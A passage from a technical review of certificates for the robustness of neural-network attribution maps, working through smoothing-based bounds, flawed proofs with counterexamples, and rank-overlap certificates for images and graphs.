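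The biggest gap is that Wang and Kong report no attack on the center-smoothed maps. The five bounds are loose in the sense that they permit large changes. Showing that they also permit much larger changes than an attacker can cause would require attacking the maps and measuring how far they turn.

The two kinds of looseness can differ greatly. With the CLIP encoder, their added modules and σ = 0.5, Xia and colleagues could certify a cosine above 0.5 for 37% of images at ε = 0.5, and for fewer than 1% at ε = 0.75. But when they attacked the protected encoder with changes of size 2, the cosine stayed above 0.5 for 98% of images. Attacks only give an optimistic estimate of robustness, and this certificate uses averaging, so the figures don't carry over to center-smoothed maps. They do show that an output can be hard to change in practice even when its certificate is nearly useless.

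No replication of the test appears to have been published. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes earlier certificates as bounds on one similarity score per image, and certifies individual pixels instead. A replication would take little compute, since center smoothing takes minutes per input and a gradient needs only a few times as much computation as a prediction. It would need to report the spread in degrees for several networks, noise levels and ratios, and to attack the smoothed maps. Until then, "too loose to be meaningful" fairly describes the five published bounds, but has not been shown to hold for center smoothing of attribution maps in general.

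## Bounding the angle between averaged attribution maps

Wang and Kong rejected center smoothing and instead proposed a certificate that bounds the angle by which an attack can rotate the average of the noisy attribution maps. Their proof relies mainly on the volumes of two overlapping balls, but its last step is wrong, and the corrected argument gives no guarantee for any of the attack sizes in their main results. Averaging can still give valid certificates, but only for input changes smaller than the noise on a single pixel value.

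### How far an averaged map can move

Let g be an attribution method such as integrated gradients. The smoothed map h(x) is the average of g over all points in a ball of radius r around x. SmoothGrad averages over Gaussian noise instead. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) had already averaged gradients over a uniform neighbourhood, but without a certificate of this kind.

Suppose an attacker moves the input a distance ε, from x to x′. Let s be the fraction of each ball that lies inside the other, and let M be an upper bound on the length of any map g.

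1. Points in the overlap count equally in both averages, so they cancel in the difference h(x′) − h(x).
2. What remains is a crescent from each ball, which makes up a share 1 − s of that ball's volume.
3. No map is longer than M, so each crescent contributes a vector of length at most M(1 − s).
4. The averaged map therefore moves by at most the sum of the two.

In the notation of the paper, V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U the combined volume of the two crescents, so the length a of the move satisfies

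$$a\;\le\;M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}\;=\;2M(1-s).$$

This part of the proof is correct. It remains to find how far a vector of length ‖h(x)‖ can turn when it moves by a. Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine between the old and new maps is at least

$$T=\frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2+M^2V_U^2/V_S^2}}.$$

This is the cosine after a move of the maximum length at right angles to the old map.

### The published guarantees

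Wang and Kong computed T for integrated gradients, estimating each average from 100,000 noisy copies. The table gives some of their results. IGR is a training method that penalizes any change in the direction of the integrated gradients when the input shifts slightly.

| Images and network | ε | r = 1.5 | r = 2.5 | r = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
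| MNIST, IGR | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| MNIST, IGR | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

They also fixed the cosine and solved for the largest attack. With r = 3.5 on MNIST, they report that the largest input change that still guarantees a cosine of 0.9 is 0.40 to 0.42, depending on the network. For a cosine of 0.8, it is 0.43 to 0.45.

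To test the bounds, they attacked each MNIST test image 20 times at every combination of r and ε, or 200,000 attacked images per setting. None of the maps turned further than T allows.

### Where the proof fails

The following check is a new, unpublished calculation for a map of length 1 that can move by up to 0.75. If the map moves at right angles to its original direction, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.75), it turns by 37 degrees and the cosine is 0.8. If it moves partly backwards, to (0.44, 0.50), it turns by 49 degrees and the cosine is 0.66. Both moves have the same length, but the second turns the map further because it also shortens it.

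The appendix of the paper sets up the right equation for the worst direction and then solves it incorrectly. If θ is the angle between the move and the old map, the solution given is cos θ = 0, a right angle. Substituting this back does not satisfy the equation. The correct solution is cos θ = −a/‖h(x)‖, which gives

$$\cos\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\;\ge\;\sqrt{1-\frac{a^2}{\|h(x)\|^2}}\qquad\text{if } a<\|h(x)\|,$$

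where a now stands for the largest possible move, 2M(1 − s). This is the arcsine rule for short maps from earlier, written as a cosine. As before, there is no guarantee once a reaches ‖h(x)‖.

The two formulas differ little for small moves, where a published guarantee of 0.9 becomes 0.87. The gap widens as the move grows, and a published guarantee of 0.8 becomes 0.66. T falls to 0.707 when a equals ‖h(x)‖, so any published value at or below 0.707 guarantees nothing. The paper lists 57 values of T for fixed attack sizes on MNIST and ImageNet, and all of them are below that threshold, with a maximum of 0.64.

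A one-dimensional example shows that the theorem, not just its proof, is wrong. Let the score be |x|, which a network with two ReLU units can compute. The gradient is 1 for x > 0 and −1 for x < 0, so M = 1. Take r = 1 and move the input from 0.5 to −0.5.

- The interval around 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 1.5. Three quarters of it lie to the right of zero, so the average gradient is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.
- By symmetry, the average gradient at −0.5 is −0.5. The map has reversed, and the cosine is −1.
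- The two intervals share half their length, so s = 0.5 and a is at most 1. The theorem then promises a cosine of at least 0.5/√(0.25 + 1), or 0.45.

The map in this example moves by exactly 1, so the limit on a cannot be improved in general. Adding features that the score ignores does not change this. A larger ball does not help either. Wang and Kong argue that the cosine approaches 1 as r grows because the two balls overlap almost completely, but the average gradient also gets shorter. In this example it shrinks in proportion to the move, so the cosine stays at −1 for every r above 0.5.

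The paper appears to have no later version or published correction. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Towards robust explainability of deep neural networks against attribution attacks* (April 2024), predates the paper. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, which came out a year later, still lists the paper among those that certify the similarity of whole maps.

### Values that are too high for the theorem

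A second problem, independent of the first, is that some published values of T are higher than is possible. An average of maps cannot be longer than the longest of them, so ‖h(x)‖ is at most M, and the ratio of a to ‖h(x)‖ is at least 2(1 − s). This sets an upper limit on T that does not depend on the network. For MNIST with r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5, the balls share about 4.5% of their volume, and T cannot exceed 0.464, but the published values are 0.51, 0.59 and 0.64. Of the 39 values for MNIST, 17 are above their limits. Averaging over images cannot explain this, since the limit applies to each image.

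The most likely cause is that M was too small. Wang and Kong chose integrated gradients because they are "well-bounded due to the axiom of completeness", which states that the scores in a map add up to the change in the model's output between the reference input and x. However, completeness limits the sum of the scores, not the length of the map. Suppose a class probability depends only on the difference between two features, and rises steeply from 0 to 1 as the first overtakes the second. With reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the features are equal along the whole path. Their integrated gradients could be 10 and −10, which add up to 0 as completeness requires, but the map has a length of about 14.

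For plain gradients, M is the steepest slope the network can have anywhere. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, note that computing this slope exactly is intractable for unrestricted deep networks and that the known upper limits are usually very large. A very large M would make even the corrected bound useless. A simple fix is to rescale each noisy map to length 1 before averaging, as is usually done, which makes M equal to 1.

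### What 200,000 attacks can show

The results suggest that, on these networks, this particular attack does not turn a typical averaged map on MNIST by more than 50 to 73 degrees, the angles that correspond to the published bounds. But a certificate also has to cover attacks that nobody has tried, and any formula that returned low enough numbers would have passed the same test.

In addition, the attack was designed to push the 100 highest-scored pixels out of the top 100, not to break the bound on the cosine. Computing its steps required replacing the network's ReLU units with a smooth approximation, and it used averages of only 300 noisy copies.

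A wrong formula might pass such a test because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a change unrelated to the old map is almost perpendicular to it, and T is correct for perpendicular changes. The formula fails when the change points backwards along the map, and an attack on the top 100 pixels doesn't specifically search for such changes.

Wang and Kong plot the gap between the bound and the attacked cosine for the 200 CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, with the smallest gaps. They interpret the small positive gaps as a sign that the bound is valid and tight. That would be reasonable if the proof were sound, but otherwise the images on which an indirect attack comes close to the bound are the ones where a better attack is most likely to cross it.

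Averaging had mixed effects on robustness. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.5, it raised the top-1,000 overlap after an attack from 0.47 to 0.53 for the integrated gradients of an ordinary network, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.67 for a network trained with IG-NORM. For the plain gradients of the ordinary network, the overlap rose from 0.34 to 0.39. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so two unrelated maps would have an overlap of 0.33. The attack therefore left the plain gradients with almost no agreement beyond chance, with or without averaging.

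### Why the balls barely overlap

The overlap of the two balls consists of two equal caps, which meet at the flat surface halfway between the centers. So the share s is the probability that the component of the noise along the direction of the attack is larger than ε/2 in absolute value.

In many dimensions that component is small, because the noise vector's length is spread over all the coordinates. The component's standard deviation is about r/√d, where d is the number of input values. On MNIST with r = 3.5, this is 0.125, so an attack of size 0.5 needs a component of at least two standard deviations, which happens about 4.5% of the time. On ImageNet, the same attack needs a component of at least 28 standard deviations.

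The next table gives results from the corrected argument with r = 3.5. A guarantee requires 2M(1 − s) to be smaller than ‖h(x)‖, which is at most M, so the balls must share more than half of their volume. The last row gives the largest attack for which they share that much. The table's values are best cases, since ‖h(x)‖ equals M only if all the maps in the ball have the same length and direction.

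| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input values | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Noise per value (standard deviation) | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Shared volume at ε = 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.007% | effectively 0 |
| Largest ε with any guarantee | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.012 |

For MNIST, guaranteeing a cosine of 0.9 requires ε below 0.07, and guaranteeing 0.8 requires ε below 0.10. The published limits of 0.40 to 0.45 are more than four times as large. For an attack of ε = 0.5 on ImageNet, Wang and Kong calculate that the ball needs a radius of 48 to guarantee a cosine of 0.8 and 75 to guarantee 0.9, and they describe these radii as extremely large. The corrected argument gives no guarantee unless the radius is above 144.

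Most of the effect comes from keeping r fixed, so it does not show that high dimension rules out such certificates. A radius of 3.5 adds substantial noise to a small MNIST digit, but on a large photograph the noise has a standard deviation of only about two brightness levels out of 255 per value. The largest attack with any guarantee is about 1.35σ whatever the number of pixels, where σ = r/√d is the noise per value. The share s is also practically the same as for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

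The published settings look very ambitious when measured by the ratio of ε to σ. For ε = 0.5, this ratio ranges from 4 to 28 on MNIST and from 55 to almost 390 on ImageNet. With 100,000 noisy copies, even a class label can be certified only up to a ratio of 3.8.

The corrected bound is useful at much smaller ratios of ε to σ. Suppose each noisy map has length 1 and their average has length 0.5, which means the maps' directions vary considerably. At ε = σ/4, the average can move by at most 0.20, so its cosine similarity to the original average stays above 0.91. With σ = 0.25, this covers input changes of up to 0.06 for images of any size. For these maps, the guarantee disappears at ε = 0.64σ.

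### Assuming that the map changes linearly

Wang and Kong gave the correct formula a year earlier in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023). They use the same square root as above to convert a limit on how far a map can move into a limit on how much its angle can change, and state that this holds only if the distance moved is no greater than the map's norm.

The weak point of the 2023 bound is the distance, which involves no smoothing and assumes that the map changes linearly with the input throughout the region the attacker can reach. An input change of size ε then moves the map by at most ξε, where ξ is the largest singular value of the matrix of the map's derivatives (the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector).

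The resulting limits are far tighter than anything obtained by smoothing. For robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.1, attacks turned the maps by 0.3 to 2.7 degrees on average, and the bound was between 3.8 and 4.8 degrees. But real networks are only approximately linear at this scale, and at ε = 0.05 on MNIST, up to 6.2% of attacked maps moved further than ξε. These l2 tests also used an ordinary attack on the predicted label, so an attack aimed at the map might produce more violations.

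Wang and Kong respond by measuring how far the map moves at one test point, a distance ε away in the direction that is worst under the linear model. If the map moves further than ξε, they scale the bound up to match. None of their attacks exceeded the adjusted bound, so it is a good estimate, but testing one point cannot rule out a larger move elsewhere.

For ReLU networks, the linear assumption can fail completely. In the earlier example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) jumps by 90 degrees but has zero derivatives on either side of the jump, so the bound would imply that the gradient never changes. Wang and Kong avoid this by replacing the ReLU units with smooth ones, so their result applies to a modified network.

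### Using the limits of a probability

The overlap argument treats the noisy maps as arbitrary vectors of length at most M. Gradients have more structure because they are all gradients of the same score. If this score is a class probability, which stays between 0 and 1, Gaussian smoothing limits how fast its average gradient can change, however steep the network is.

Let F be the probability the network gives to a class, or simply 1 when it chooses that class and 0 otherwise. Let p(x) be the average of F over Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ. The gradient of p is

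$$\nabla p(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,F(x+\eta)\big].$$

This follows from moving the derivative off F and onto the density of the noise, so F doesn't need to be smooth or even continuous. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, give the general formula for derivatives of any order. For the second derivative along a direction u of length 1, it yields

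$$u^\top\nabla^2p(x)\,u=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z^2-1)\,F(x+\eta)\big],$$

where Z = u·η/σ is a standard normal variable.

Since F lies between 0 and 1, this expression is largest when F is 1 wherever |Z| exceeds 1 and 0 elsewhere. The expectation is then 2φ(1), or 0.484, where φ is the standard normal density. The opposite choice of F gives −0.484. The second derivative is therefore at most 0.484/σ² in size along every direction. This gives the limit mentioned earlier, that an input change of length ε can move the gradient by at most

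$$\frac{0.484\,\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}.$$

This limit does not depend on the number of pixels or on M. Applying the corrected angle formula to it gives a certificate for SmoothGrad, provided that it averages gradients of the class probability. The certificate does not cover gradients of the raw class score, which has no upper or lower bound.

For example, take σ = 0.5, a smoothed probability of 0.8 and a gradient of length 0.4. An input change of 0.1 can move the gradient by at most 0.19, so the gradient turns by at most 29 degrees and the cosine of that angle stays above 0.87. At a change of 0.2 the guaranteed cosine is only 0.25, and beyond 0.207 there is no guarantee. If the gradient had length 0.1 instead, the guarantee would end at a change of 0.05.

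### When the gradient is too short

The length of the gradient is therefore decisive. Levine and colleagues show that the gradient of a smoothed probability p can be no longer than φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. This limit falls quickly as p approaches 1, because a probability near its maximum has little room to change. Even under the best conditions, the certificate cannot reach further than the values in the third column of the following table.

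| Smoothed probability p | Longest possible gradient | Furthest change with any guarantee | The same, using p to limit the curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40/σ | 0.82σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.9 | 0.18/σ | 0.36σ | 0.44σ |
| 0.99 | 0.027/σ | 0.055σ | 0.27σ |
| 0.999 | 0.0034/σ | 0.007σ | 0.21σ |

The last column refines the same calculation, and the gain is large for confident predictions. The second derivative is largest when F equals 1 only where |Z| exceeds 1, in which case F averages 0.32. If p is 0.99, F must be 1 nearly everywhere, and the magnitude of the second derivative at x is at most 0.075/σ². This limit loosens away from x, but the Gaussian shift bound controls how fast p can fall, so one can add up the limits along the path.

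Higher confidence still weakens the gradient's certificate. As p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the label's certified radius grows from 1.3σ to 3.1σ, but the largest change for which the gradient has any guarantee falls from 0.44σ to 0.21σ. With noise of σ = 0.125, roughly what Wang and Kong used on MNIST, even the best entry in the table covers only changes up to 0.10.

Real gradients are often shorter than the limit. They reach it only if F is a half-space, with the class on one side of a flat boundary and all other classes on the other. That is the worst case for the label but the best for the map, since the gradient then points in the same direction everywhere. If rival classes lie on two opposite sides of the input, their effects on the gradient cancel. Levine and colleagues give the example of an input in a slice between two parallel boundaries. At the middle of the slice the gradient is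 zero, whatever the value of p, so no certificate of this kind can bound its direction.

The certifier also has to estimate the gradient from samples. One method multiplies each noise vector by the network's vote and averages the products. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that the whole vector takes about 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and close to a trillion for ImageNet. The vector's length alone takes far fewer samples, and they estimated it with 200,000 noisy copies for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. That is enough to compute how far the exact map could turn, but the user would still see an imprecise estimate of that map.

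Averaging the network's own gradients usually gives a much cleaner map, but the result has no guarantee unless the certifier knows how steep the network can be. Suppose one entry of the gradient is 2,000 for one noisy copy in 2,000 and zero for the rest. Its true average is 1, but in a sample of 1,000 copies there is a 61% chance that every value of that entry is zero.

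## Certifying how many of the top features stay on top

A certificate for the direction of a map fails when the gradient is short, and a network's gradients have no known upper limit. Ranks avoid both problems because the n features of a map always rank from 1 to n, however long the gradient is. Levine and colleagues therefore certify the order of the scores rather than their values. Their certificate is a lower bound on the top-K overlap between the maps before and after an attack.

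An attacked map can be closer to the original in Euclidean distance than another and still keep fewer of its top features. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows two attacked maps of the same image. The closer map kept only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant one kept 92%.

### When one feature must outrank another

Levine and colleagues take the absolute values of the gradient for each noisy copy of the image and scale them to lie between 0 and 1. Let s_i be the average score of feature i over the noise. By the Gaussian shift bound, an input change of length at most ε lowers Φ⁻¹(s_i) by at most ε/σ, and raises Φ⁻¹(s_j) for any other feature j by at most ε/σ. Feature i therefore stays ahead of feature j if

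$$\Phi^{-1}(s_i)-\Phi^{-1}(s_j)\;\ge\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

This is the same condition as for a label and its runner-up. A feature with an average score of 0.8 stays ahead of one with 0.2 for input changes up to 0.84σ, but a feature with 0.55 stays ahead of one with 0.45 only up to 0.13σ. Nobody can improve the condition for a single pair without knowing more about the maps, because feature i might score 1 on one side of a flat boundary and feature j might score 1 on the far side of a parallel one. A single change then lowers i's average score and raises j's as much as the bound allows.

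### From pairs to an overlap

Suppose an attack replaces m of the top K features. At least one feature that leaves had rank K − m + 1 or better, and at least one that enters had rank K + m or worse. The entering feature must have overtaken the leaving one. So if the feature at rank K − m + 1 provably stays ahead of the one at rank K + m, the attack can replace at most m − 1 features.

Here is a map with six features and K = 3:

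| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score s | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Φ⁻¹(s) | 1.28 | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.84 | −1.64 |

- To replace one feature, the attacker needs D to overtake C, which the bound rules out for ε up to 0.13σ.
- To replace two, E has to overtake B, which is impossible up to 0.84σ.
- To replace all three, F has to overtake A, which is impossible up to 1.46σ.

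At ε = σ/2, at least two of A, B and C stay in the top three. A is one of them, because only B can overtake it. The certificate doesn't determine whether the other is B or C. An overlap certificate gives only the minimum number of top features that remain, so guarantees for individual pixels need a separate argument.

The paper's theorem is slightly weaker than its proof allows, because it requires the feature at rank i to stay ahead of the one at rank 2K − i, when staying ahead of rank 2K − i + 1 would be enough. In the toy map, this lowers the limit for keeping two features from 0.84σ to 0.48σ, and the theorem can never certify all three, since C would have to stay ahead of itself. An ImageNet map has tens of thousands of top features, so one rank makes no difference there.

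### Why SmoothGrad's scores are too close together

The certifier only has estimates of the averages, so even with no attack, it can certify the order of two features only if their estimates differ by at least twice the sampling error. For an ImageNet image, the required gap is 0.79 with 50 noisy copies, as mentioned earlier, and 0.062 (twice 0.031) with 8,192.

Even with the larger sample, Levine and colleagues obtained vacuous bounds for SmoothGrad on ImageNet. For a variant that averages squared gradients, the best overlap they could guarantee was 0.00023 of K, or about 7 of the top 30,106 values.

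Scaling seems to be the main problem. Dividing each noisy map by its largest entry pushes nearly all the other scores towards zero. If the largest entry is 50 times the typical one, typical scores are around 0.02, and no two of them can differ by as much as 0.062. Squaring makes this worse by shrinking the typical score to 0.0004.

One of their experiments supports this explanation. They clipped the largest 1% of the entries in each noisy map to 1, divided the rest by the value at that cut-off, and set the low entries to zero. This gave useful bounds, while the same method without the clipping gave nearly vacuous ones, so a small number of extreme gradients had caused most of the looseness.

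### Ones and zeros

Their main method, *Sparsified SmoothGrad*, sets the top fraction τ of entries in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages the maps. A feature's score is the share of noisy copies in which it is in the top set. For example, if one feature always scores 0.04 and another always scores 0.02, and the cut-off lies between them, their averages become 1 and 0.

The resulting map no longer shows how large the gradients are. A feature with a gradient 100 times the cut-off counts the same as one just above the cut-off, and all features that make the top set every time are tied. With 50 copies there are only 51 possible scores, so ties are common. When Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) broke such ties at random in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, the top few pixels were so inaccurate at locating the labelled object that the paper's plot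 omits their results. The map shows only how reliably each feature belongs to the top set. That is probably enough for a reader who only looks at the highlighted region, but not for one who wants to know which feature mattered most.

The ones and zeros also give a simple rule for single features. A feature that is in the top set in at least half of the copies has a score of at least 0.5. Since the scores in a map add up to τn, fewer than 2τn features can have a score above 0.5. With weak attacks and unlimited sampling, a feature whose median rank is in the top 10% will therefore stay in the top 20%. But with 8,192 copies, σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.03, the rule guarantees only that it stays in the top 31%.

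Some of this loss is avoidable. Levine and colleagues use an error of 0.031 for every score, which is right for arbitrary values between 0 and 1. But a count of ones and zeros follows a binomial distribution, whose exact bounds are much tighter when the fraction of ones is near 0 or 1. For a feature that makes the top set in all 8,192 copies, the exact error is 0.002. Using that error raises the largest attack for which any two features could keep a certified order from 1.9σ to 2.9σ, by a calculation that is not in the paper.

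### What the ImageNet certificates cover

Levine and colleagues tested the method on 64 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 network. They set K to 20% of the features, used an l2 radius of 0.03, and plotted the guaranteed overlap that 60% of the images reached or exceeded. (An appendix calls this the 60th percentile of the certificates, but by the usual definition only 40% of the images would reach the 60th percentile.) Sparsified SmoothGrad guaranteed considerably more overlap than SmoothGrad, and its maps looked about as good.

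A radius of 0.03 is tiny, though. In an image with 256 brightness levels, it allows an attacker to change 58 of the 150,528 values by one level each. Saving the photograph again in a compressed format would usually change far more. When K is 20% of the features, two unrelated maps share 20% of their top features by chance, so a guaranteed overlap below 20% doesn't rule out a completely unrelated map.

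The certificate also compares the sampled map of the original image with the exact average map of the attacked one, which nobody can compute. A user can only estimate the second map by sampling, and so has to allow for sampling error, which may move nearly tied features at the cutoff into or out of the top set.

Levine and colleagues say that the certificate appears loose for larger attacks. When they attacked maps of CIFAR-10 images, the clipped version of their method was much more robust than SmoothGrad, but only about as robust as the variant with squared gradients, which has almost no certified overlap on ImageNet. The two experiments used different images and networks, but the contrast suggests that the certificates differ mainly because of the proof, not because one kind of map is harder to attack. The attack was not the strongest possible, because it computed its steps on a separately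 trained network and used only 512 noisy copies, while the maps it targeted averaged 8,192.

They also tested whether a robust classifier has robust maps. On MNIST, they trained one small network in the ordinary way and another to resist attacks on its labels, then attacked the gradient maps of both. Training for robust labels barely changed the overlap between the top 25% of pixels before and after the attack, which was 57.3% for the ordinary network and 58.5% for the robust one. The attack was strong, with a length of about 3 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or a third of the length of a typical digit. Still, training against attacks on the map itself raised the overlap above 80% at the same attack size, with little loss of accuracy. The experiment covers only one small network, and the better training method provides no certificate.

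### A bound from differential privacy

Liu and colleagues also average ranks, but with a softer cut-off. In each noisy map, a feature gets a score that depends only on its rank and falls gradually around a chosen position, and the scores in a map add up to 1. Their certificate comes from *differential privacy*, a theory of how added noise can stop published statistics from revealing any one person's data. It measures the difference between two distributions P and Q by the *Rényi divergence* of order α > 1,

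$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The argument is easiest to follow as a lottery over features:

1. Draw a noisy copy of the image, rank its features, and pick one at random with probability equal to its score. The average map gives each feature's chance of winning.
2. With Gaussian noise, moving the image by ε changes the distribution of noisy copies by a divergence of αε²/(2σ²).
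3. Ranking and picking cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the lotteries before and after the attack differ by at most the same amount.
4. Replacing a given share of the top K features requires some minimum divergence. The cheapest way is to level the scores of the weakest features in the top K and the strongest ones outside it. If this costs more than αε²/(2σ²), no attack of size ε can do it.

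The argument is sound for l2 attacks, but it isn't obviously an improvement on the pairwise condition of Levine and colleagues. Suppose each of the top K features makes the top set in 80% of the noisy copies, and each of the next K/2 features does so in 20%. A new calculation with exact averages and a sharp cut-off shows that the divergence bound guarantees an attacker can't replace half of the top features for ε up to 0.46σ. The pairwise condition guarantees this up to at least 0.84σ.

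Liu and colleagues claim tighter bounds for a different kind of attack, which may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount L (the l∞ norm). They use noise with a flatter distribution than the Gaussian, and report the following overlaps for photographs from the VOC2007 collection, with σ = 0.1 per value:

| L | Overlap after attack | Guaranteed overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
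| 0.03 | 0.656 | 0.508 |
| 0.04 | 0.628 | 0.271 |

These guarantees would be remarkable, because a change of 0.03 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has an l2 length of 11.6, or 116σ. But the proof has a gap. Its key lemma computes the divergence for one pixel value, and the theorem applies the result to the whole image. The divergences for different values add up because the noise on each is independent. If the attacker changes all the values, the total is about 150,000 times the figure for one.

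A simple example confirms that the theorem is wrong. Imagine a network that relies on one set of features in dark images, with average brightness below 0.5, and on an entirely different set in brighter ones. Take an image with an average brightness of 0.49. Noise with σ = 0.1 almost cancels out over 150,528 values, moving the average by only about 0.0003, so every noisy copy gives the map for dark images. If every value in the image rises by 0.03, every noisy copy gives the map for bright images instead. None of the original top features stay on top, but the published formula still guarantees that some do.

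*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) had already proved that no certificate this strong is possible for arbitrary models. For a family of noise distributions that includes the one Liu and colleagues use, the largest l∞ radius that can be certified shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With σ = 0.1, n = 150,528 and a label probability of 0.99 against 0.01, the radius is at most 0.0022, about half a brightness level. Whether a feature belongs to the top set is also a two-valued label, so the same limit applies.

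This error doesn't affect the measured overlaps, which are higher for the softer scores. With 15 noisy copies, the overlap after an attack was 60.8%, compared with 47.7% for Sparsified SmoothGrad. With 30 copies, it was 65.7%, compared with 57.0%. The attack targeted the plain gradient map, and both methods were then given the changed image, so a direct attack might do more damage. Much of the lost overlap may not come from the attack. About a third of the top features had already changed at L = 0.02, and doubling L to 0.04 reduced the overlap by less than 5 percentage points more. Even without an attack, two maps of the same image, each averaged over 50 noisy copies, would differ somewhat.

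### Ranking thickness

Chen and colleagues change the network instead of smoothing its maps. They define the *thickness* of a pair of features as the average gap between their scores along straight lines from x to nearby inputs. The thickness of a map is the average over all pairs with one feature inside the top k and one outside. In a thick ranking, the top features score well above the rest throughout the neighbourhood of x.

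Computing the ranking's thickness during training would be slow, so the R2ET method increases it indirectly by rewarding a large gap at x and low curvature of the class probability, which keeps the gap from closing quickly. The lower bound behind this approach uses only the curvature at x, so it is reliable only if the curvature is similar nearby.

The table shows the top-k overlap, in percent, after an attack aimed at the ranking. Here k is 8 for Bank, a tabular dataset, and 50 for the others. ADHD is a graph dataset.

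| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 83.0 |
| Low curvature only | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 78.4 |
| Large gaps only | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 100.0 |
| Both (R2ET) | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 80.4 |

The gain over ordinary training is large on three of the four datasets. On the two image datasets, adding the new ingredient to low curvature adds little. On Bank, the new ingredient works best on its own. The overlap also depends on the attack. With ordinary training on ADHD, it is 81.1% under an attack that maximizes the Euclidean change in the map and 45.5% under the attack on the ranking.

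All of these are measurements. The conference version, *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, published at NeurIPS in 2024, adds a certificate. Let H_i be the vector of derivatives of feature i's score with respect to the input. No pair of features changes order as long as

$$\|\delta\|\;\le\;\min_{i,j}\;\frac{\text{gap between the scores of } i \text{ and } j}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x')-H_j(x')\|},$$

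where the maximum runs over the whole neighbourhood. If the gap is 0.02 and the difference in derivatives never exceeds 0.5, the order is safe for changes up to 0.04. The statement is correct for smooth networks, but it is hard to use. Finding the maximum for a deep network is intractable in general, and the smallest gap among thousands of features is close to zero. Chen and colleagues use the result to motivate their training method, since a larger ratio would stop every attack, but found the ratio itself too unstable to train on directly.

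Smoothing limits how fast the gradient can change, but the resulting certified radius is too small to be useful. The earlier curvature limit of 0.484/σ² for a smoothed class probability means that an input change of length ε can close the gap between two gradient entries by at most 0.68ε/σ². But the gradient has 150,528 entries and a length of at most 0.40/σ, so a typical entry is at most about 0.001/σ. A gap of that size is safe only for changes up to 0.0015σ. If the same two features made the top set in 80% and 20% of the noisy copies, their order could be certified up to 0.84σ. Counting how often each feature makes the top set is therefore a much better basis for a certificate than comparing raw gradients, at least when the image is large.

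### Votes over parts of a graph

Later work applies the counting idea to inputs with separate parts. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) certifies the k edges of a graph that an explanation method marks as most important, against an attacker who may add or delete up to M edges.

Their method, XGNNCert, uses a fixed hash function rather than random noise. The function assigns every possible edge to one of T groups, and the method builds one subgraph per group. Each subgraph contains the input graph's edges from its own group, plus all possible edges from some of the other groups, whether or not they exist in the input. These added edges are the same for every input, so changing M edges affects at most M subgraphs. An edge gets a vote from each subgraph in which it scores near the top, provided the network gives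 that subgraph the majority label. The k edges with the most votes form the explanation.

Each affected subgraph can take one vote from edge i and give one to edge j, so i stays ahead if its lead is more than 2M votes. An edge with 50 votes stays ahead of one with 30 for up to nine changed edges. The overlap then follows much as it does for images, except that the certificate must also allow for edges the attacker adds. The guarantee has no sampling error and also covers the predicted label. On one synthetic collection, where the correct explanation has five edges, at least two of them were guaranteed to remain when the attacker changed 6.2 edges on average.

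This guarantee is more tangible than the one for ImageNet, since changing six edges is a real attack on a small graph. It works because each edge belongs to only one group, whereas an attacker who can alter every pixel slightly would affect every group at once.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) certifies a different kind of overlap, for classifiers that take a vote over random subsets of the features. When an attacker changes the label by altering up to T features, the certificate gives a minimum number of the altered features that must appear among the most important ones in the new explanation. The attacker can only influence subsets that contain an altered feature, so the votes that flip the label help identify the altered features. A stable map would be a failure here, because the explanation should shift to those features.

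## Certifying the importance of single pixels

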